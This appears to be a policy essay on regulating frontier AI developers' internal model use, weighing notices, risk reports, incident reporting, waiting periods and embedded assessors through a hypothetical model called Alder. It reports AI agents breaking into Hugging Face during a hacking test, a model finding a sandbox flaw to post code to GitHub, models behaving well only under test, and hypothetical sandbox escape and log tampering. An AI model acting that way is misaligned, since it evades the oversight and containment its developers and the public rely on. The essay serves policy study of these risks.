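A regulatory gap can last for decades when outsiders have no easy way to notice the harm, as at Fayetteville Works. But gaps do not always last until a disaster, as Britain's early rules on genetic engineering show. California's law on frontier AI, which covers internal use, took effect six months before the Hugging Face break-in.

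### Where the cases match

Before 2002, the US government did not know which laboratories held anthrax, and AI regulators similarly do not know which models developers run internally. But a register of models would go out of date faster than a register of pathogens. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can split an internal system into several variants that then change separately.

Even a state with subpoena powers may struggle to get this information. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. This is one side's account of a dispute now in court.

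The weapons plants partly match frontier AI, because AI developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Hanford's managers turned off their scrubbers for the Green Run, and AI developers sometimes remove safeguards from models they use in-house. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which are built to comply with any request and which developers use for research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

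AI companies' willingness may not last. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points, according to KQED. But AI companies are much more exposed to outside pressure than the weapons plants were. The government kept the Green Run secret for 37 years, whereas California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

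For AI systems that change after approval, Knight Capital's router is a closer parallel than JPMorgan's risk model, which was already faulty when reviewers approved it. The router contained old code that had done nothing for years but became dangerous when the company reused a setting. An internal AI model that staff keep changing after its assessment could become dangerous in a similar way.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, contrast drugs with financial products. A drug usually does not become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. They think AI needs rules more like those for banks, which apply to the company and its activities as a whole.

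### Where AI is different

Regulators can measure how much methyl isocyanate a plant holds, and a company that cuts its stock to get below a threshold also makes its plant safer. Training computation, the closest equivalent for AI, is harder to define and a weaker guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in a proposed California law. A model can also perform better when it has more computing power to work through each question, and a training threshold does not count that computing power.

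Copying makes stocktaking less useful too. A stocktake can reveal that a drum of solvent was stolen, but not that a model's weights were copied, because the original is still in place. Pathogens are a better comparison, because a thief can grow more bacteria from a tiny sample. The pathogen rules therefore cover even a single vial, but only of a listed organism. There is no comparable list of dangerous models, and a company may not know what a new model can do until it has trained and tested it.

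AI also has no clear boundary between research and use comparable to the first human volunteer in drug law. Kwon and Casper warn that a narrow research exemption could burden legitimate experiments, while a broad one would be easy to exploit. The 1977 US recombinant DNA proposal would have avoided this problem by covering all "production or use", but Congress never passed it, so the approach remains untested.

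The small number of developers should make regulation easier, because an agency could get to know each one well. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten at the American frontier, while the EPA's chemical accident rules cover more than 11,000 facilities. But a small number is not enough on its own. There were few nuclear weapons plants, and their operator still had no independent regulator.

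None of the historical technologies could help build its own successor, which is perhaps their largest difference from frontier AI. Stix and colleagues worry that the leading company could use its best model to pull further ahead, and could release less to keep its advantage. Some gap already exists between internal and public models. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (2026) estimates, from a chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic, that the company's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September.

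A model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a model with the wrong goals to create new models or monitor the company's security. They also point out that if a regulated model produces a more efficient design, its successor might be more capable but use too little computation to meet the regulatory threshold. Closing the historical gaps took between two and 70 years, which could be far too slow if AI progress keeps accelerating. That is a reason to act early, but it also makes the historical fixes weaker evidence about which rules would work.

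AI companies publish much more about their in-house work than DuPont published about GenX. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in in detail, though no state law required it to. But Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, warned that companies may have growing incentives to go back on transparency promises as their models improve, because delays would cost them more revenue and news of dangerous abilities could hurt their reputations. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says voluntary reports have already "proven insufficient" and wants incident reporting to be mandatory.

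### Would rules on internal use do more harm than good?

Rules on internal use could slow the research that makes AI safer. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, accepts that researchers need realistic conditions to test dangerous abilities such as hacking, but not unrestricted access to outside systems. Requiring permission can do serious harm at the wrong moment. It delayed COVID-19 testing because laboratories with working tests could not use them on patients without approval.

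One answer is to exempt safety work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company wait for a fixed period before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing. But the attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability, so a simple exemption for safety testing could exempt some of the most dangerous work. The exemption would need conditions, like those in chemical law, which limits quantities used in research and requires a qualified person to supervise.

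Critics also worry about trade secrets. The precedents are fairly encouraging, because bank examiners and nuclear inspectors routinely see confidential information. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has reported publicly on fires at a weapons laboratory without revealing weapon designs. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulators could likewise check information without publishing it, although they would need secure facilities and expert staff.

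Those examples are less helpful if a regulator wants a copy of the model itself. Unlike a bank's risk report, a model's weights would give a thief a working system. None of the civilian cases shows how a regulator could safely hold something so valuable and easy to copy. A rule can avoid this problem by letting inspectors examine a model on the company's own computers, but incident reports could still help attackers if they described an unfixed flaw.

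Another objection is that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect them from competition. Research on anthrax and Ebola did not become concentrated in a few institutions after the pathogen rules took effect, which is mildly reassuring. But federal funding was also rising at the time, and AI start-ups cannot count on similar support. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spare smaller developers by covering only companies whose spending on AI research and development exceeds a high threshold, such as $1 billion a year.

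A rule that covered only developers who spend above a certain amount would miss a small developer with an unusually dangerous model. American investment law had a similar gap, which exempted the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) because it had few investors. The risk is probably modest for now, since the most capable models are very expensive to develop, but it would grow if AI-driven research made them cheaper.

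Lorica generally prefers to apply existing laws, but would also support requiring developers to report serious incidents involving internal models. Existing law covers some of the harm. Cohen and colleagues think a company might be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it removed a capable model's safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. They cite the Act's clause on recklessly causing damage and a 1991 ruling upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers.

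The clause is hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. It requires intentional, unauthorised access to a computer, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI is not known to have intended its agents to leave their test. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says British law may have a similar gap and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause such harm should be a crime.

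The threat of liability can still make companies more careful in advance. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record who approved any decision to weaken safeguards and the risk assessment behind it, because this could help the developer defend against a claim of recklessness. A regulator might ask for much the same record.

But victims can sue only if they know about the harm. The people of Wilmington could not sue over GenX until they learned it was in their water, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed anything wrong. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows another limit. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. This part of the case depends on what OpenAI told the public. Unless developers also have a duty to report, the threat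 of such lawsuits could encourage them to say less about their safety practices.

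## What rules could reach in-house AI use, and what would they cost?

Six kinds of measure could give outsiders information about an AI model before its developer releases it, or slow the developer's own use of it. Written reports are cheap, but they depend on the developer to look for problems and admit them. Outside assessors can check more for themselves, but few people are qualified to do this, and so far the companies decide how much the assessors see.

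Suppose a company finishes training a model called Alder on day 0. Its engineers start using Alder to write company code on day 5. On day 20, Alder starts helping to train its successor, for example by generating data and running experiments. The company either releases Alder on day 80 or never releases it.

Eighty days is a plausible gap between a model's first internal use and its release. Maheshwari and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, while METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before launch. Outside testers often get less time. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before release. On that schedule, testers would first see Alder on day 71, more than seven weeks after Alder began work on its successor.

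### Notice that a model exists

The simplest rule would require a developer to notify a regulator when it starts a training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, or when a model reaches a set level of ability. The closest precedent is the notice the EPA requires for new chemicals, which applies even if the maker never sells the chemical.

The United States briefly had a rule like this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned and ongoing training of the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies also had to report who held the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. New York's register lists developers but not their models.

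A computation threshold gives the regulator a clear date, even before training begins, but it misses small, efficient models. An ability threshold would catch some of those, but only after the company has tested them. Maheshwari and colleagues use a relative test, under which a company should report on an internal system if it poses a higher risk than anything the company has released, perhaps because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. This avoids a fixed number that soon goes out of date. However, once a company releases a risky model, the test would no longer cover an equally risky internal one.

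Filing a notice costs almost nothing. The bigger concern is secrecy, because competitors would like to know about a big training run months before the release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists this as a risk of disclosure. A confidential notice would mostly solve that problem, but the regulator would learn little from it about how the company uses the model.

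### Risk reports on internal use

Maheshwari and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes a single report that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. The company would write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The company would consider whether the model could do serious harm unnoticed, whether it is inclined to, and whether its access and supervision would give it the chance. It would then consider the same three questions about its own staff.

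An argument that a model is too weak to do harm will fail as models improve. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore expect evidence about a model's inclinations to matter most in the long run. This evidence is hard to collect because models sometimes behave well only when they are being tested.

If a change seriously undermined the old safety case, the company would have 14 days to submit a new one. It would also report every quarter, in case many small changes had added up to a large one. Alder's first report would be due on day 19, after two weeks of use. Access to the training systems on day 20 would give Alder new chances to do harm, so a second report could be due on day 34.

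Charnock and colleagues propose a more specific list of disclosures, including how long a model works without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to fool its own monitors. Companies would report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The list also covers models already on sale if the company uses them for sensitive internal work. That makes sense because releasing Alder on day 80 would not end its access to the company's training systems.

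Disclosure creates risks as well as paperwork. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company visibly shifts computing power to internal research, its rivals may speed up too. Details of safeguards could also help a thief or a misbehaving model get around them. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. Maheshwari and colleagues propose putting everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. The extra testing should not be too burdensome for large developers, which already run many of the same tests for public releases.

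Large chemical sites in Europe write comparable safety reports under the Seveso rules. The weakness in both cases is that the operator writes the report. Brinsa notes that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up implied by one leading indicator only as below two, while METR calculated it as 1.97 using figures from the private version. Maheshwari and colleagues would require companies to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any missing evidence. This would help a regulator ask better questions, but a company could still leave out a problem it had not looked for.

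### Incidents and near misses

A near-miss rule would require developers to report events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's threshold partly because nobody was hurt. Maheshwari and colleagues set a deliberately low threshold for their risk reports, which would include any worrying behaviour during internal use, such as a model attempting something it had no permission to do.

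Such reports can warn other developers. For example, OpenAI voluntarily described how one of its models spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, so that it could post code on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. Other developers could learn that a barrier may fail to contain a newer model even if it contained an earlier one.

Companies can report only what they notice. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that, at a minimum, companies log all internal use of frontier models, search the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on anything suspicious. Under a stronger version, they would monitor the models in real time and intervene when necessary. Logging would probably cost more than reporting, but a careful company would want the logs anyway.

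If Alder escaped its sandbox on day 30 and the company noticed a week later, a 15-day deadline like California's would require the company to report the escape to the state by day 52. If nobody noticed, there would be no report. The duty to report substantial chemical risks had the same weakness when DuPont was using PFOA.

A low reporting threshold could also overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing California's law, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. A workable compromise might be to require prompt reports when a model gets past another organisation's security or disables its developer's monitoring, and quarterly counts of all other incidents.

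### Waiting periods

Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. It calls this an experiment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a much longer wait across the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days. During either wait, the company could use the model for other work.

Anna Wang's proposal, also from November 2026, is stricter because it allows only safety testing during the wait. The company would also file the model's fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights, with an auditor. Even a slight change to the weights produces a different code, and nobody can rebuild the model from the code. The auditor could therefore check later that the company had waited, without holding the model. But a company that keeps retraining a model would keep producing new fingerprints,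 so the rule would have to define which changes restart the wait. The auditor also couldn't detect a model whose fingerprint the company never filed.

If the clock starts when training ends, Anthropic's 14-day wait would make no difference to Alder, which was not going to work on its successor until day 20. A 60-day wait would delay that work by 40 days. With a 90-day wait, customers would have Alder for ten days before the company's researchers could use it on the successor. Wang's rule, with a 14-day wait, would also stop Alder from writing company code until day 14. Wang's rule is easier to check than Amodei's version, which requires someone to decide whether a piece of code is for a product or for the next model.

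The effect could be larger over many generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

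These are medians of wide ranges. The second row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The forecasts also depend on assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so they are better for comparing the two waits than for predicting dates.

Delaying only the public release slows this process much less. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the company also holds back development and internal use.

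A wait is most useful if somebody examines the model during it. The FDA has 30 days to stop a drug trial before it starts, and the EPA normally has 90 days to review a new chemical. Nobody outside Anthropic can extend its 14-day wait. Amodei's proposed law would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

The cost is hard to estimate. A company that waits alone may lose ground to rivals that don't wait. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has accepted "costly delays" to both releases and internal deployment, including limits on one model while the company improved its monitoring. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the training delay and the 14-day experiment. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to regard the measures as very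 expensive.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors can work at a company, use its internal tools and talk to its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company supervises its models. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses.

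Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

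A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them in more detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for risk assessments | A separate agreed scope for each. Apollo has six people for four months, studying whether models undermine controls in training, testing and internal use. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
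| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had spoken of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of that pledge. The programme may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies made a more general promise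 to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has still criticised Anthropic in public and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. The lack of authority is a more serious problem, because an assessor that expects to lose access may be more cautious about what it publishes.

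Amodei has compared these assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and still missed the warnings at JPMorgan. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer match, since it can report on nuclear weapons plants but cannot give them orders. The Department of Energy has withheld information from the Board even though the law guarantees it access, and METR's access rests only on Anthropic's agreement. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to give assessors roughly the access employees have.

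Such assessments take fairly little staff time. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Finding suitable people is harder. Placing six assessors at each of the five to ten American frontier developers would require 30 to 60 people who understand frontier models and have no financial stake in the companies they assess. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that candidates are few.

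### Protection for employees who report

Employees may know about a problem long before a regulator asks about it. In its 2025 essay, METR called for much stronger whistleblower protections to assure the public that companies follow their own safety policies. California already protects staff who assess or manage serious risks. A broader law could protect contractors and ordinary engineers, who might be the first to see Alder tampering with a log.

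The Theranos case is a good precedent for whistleblower protection. The decisive inspection came after a former employee complained, although an inspector had visited the laboratory two years earlier. Employee reports are much less reliable as a routine source of information, because somebody has to recognise the problem and be willing to risk a career. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will be watching. Protecting whistleblowers costs companies little, but the agency needs a secure way to receive trade secrets and enough expertise to tell a real warning from a workplace dispute.

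### When would an outsider learn about Alder?

The table gives the first day on which anyone outside the company would learn that Alder exists. It assumes that everybody follows the rules.

| Measure | Who learns first | If released on day 80 | If never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule on internal use | Invited testers or customers | Day 71 or 80 | Never |
| Notice at a computation threshold | Regulator | Before day 0 | Before day 0 |
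| Notice at an ability threshold | Regulator | About day 5, if the company tests Alder before using it | About day 5 |
| Quarterly report only | Regulator, or customers if release comes first | Day 80 at the latest | About day 95 at the latest |
| Risk report within 14 days | Regulator | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| Incident report | Regulator | Day 52, if Alder escapes on day 30 and the company notices a week later | Day 52, or never if nobody notices an incident |
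| 14-day wait alone | Invited testers or customers | Day 71 or 80 | Never |
| Wait with a filed fingerprint | Auditor | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Assessors with access to training | Assessors | Before day 0 | Before day 0 |
| Protected employee report | Regulator | Any day, if somebody reports | Any day, or never |

The quarterly figure applies if the company filed its last report on day 4, just before it started using Alder. Its next report would not be due until about day 95, by which time Alder might have been working on its successor for 75 days. Maheshwari and colleagues' 14-day deadline avoids this delay.

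Outsiders who learn about a model early may not learn much about it. A notice filed before day 0 could not describe what Alder can do, because the company would not know yet. The auditor would have only a string of characters. Assessors would know far more, but they might have to wait before sharing it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its stay there ended.

Most of these measures would also not let a regulator stop Alder from working on its successor on day 20. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block internal training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. A wrong decision could delay useful work, as happened with coronavirus tests.

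Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to slow the whole industry. Amodei prefers to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, because this gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Under a cap, a regulator would not have to judge how dangerous Alder is, but research on models that pose little risk would also slow.
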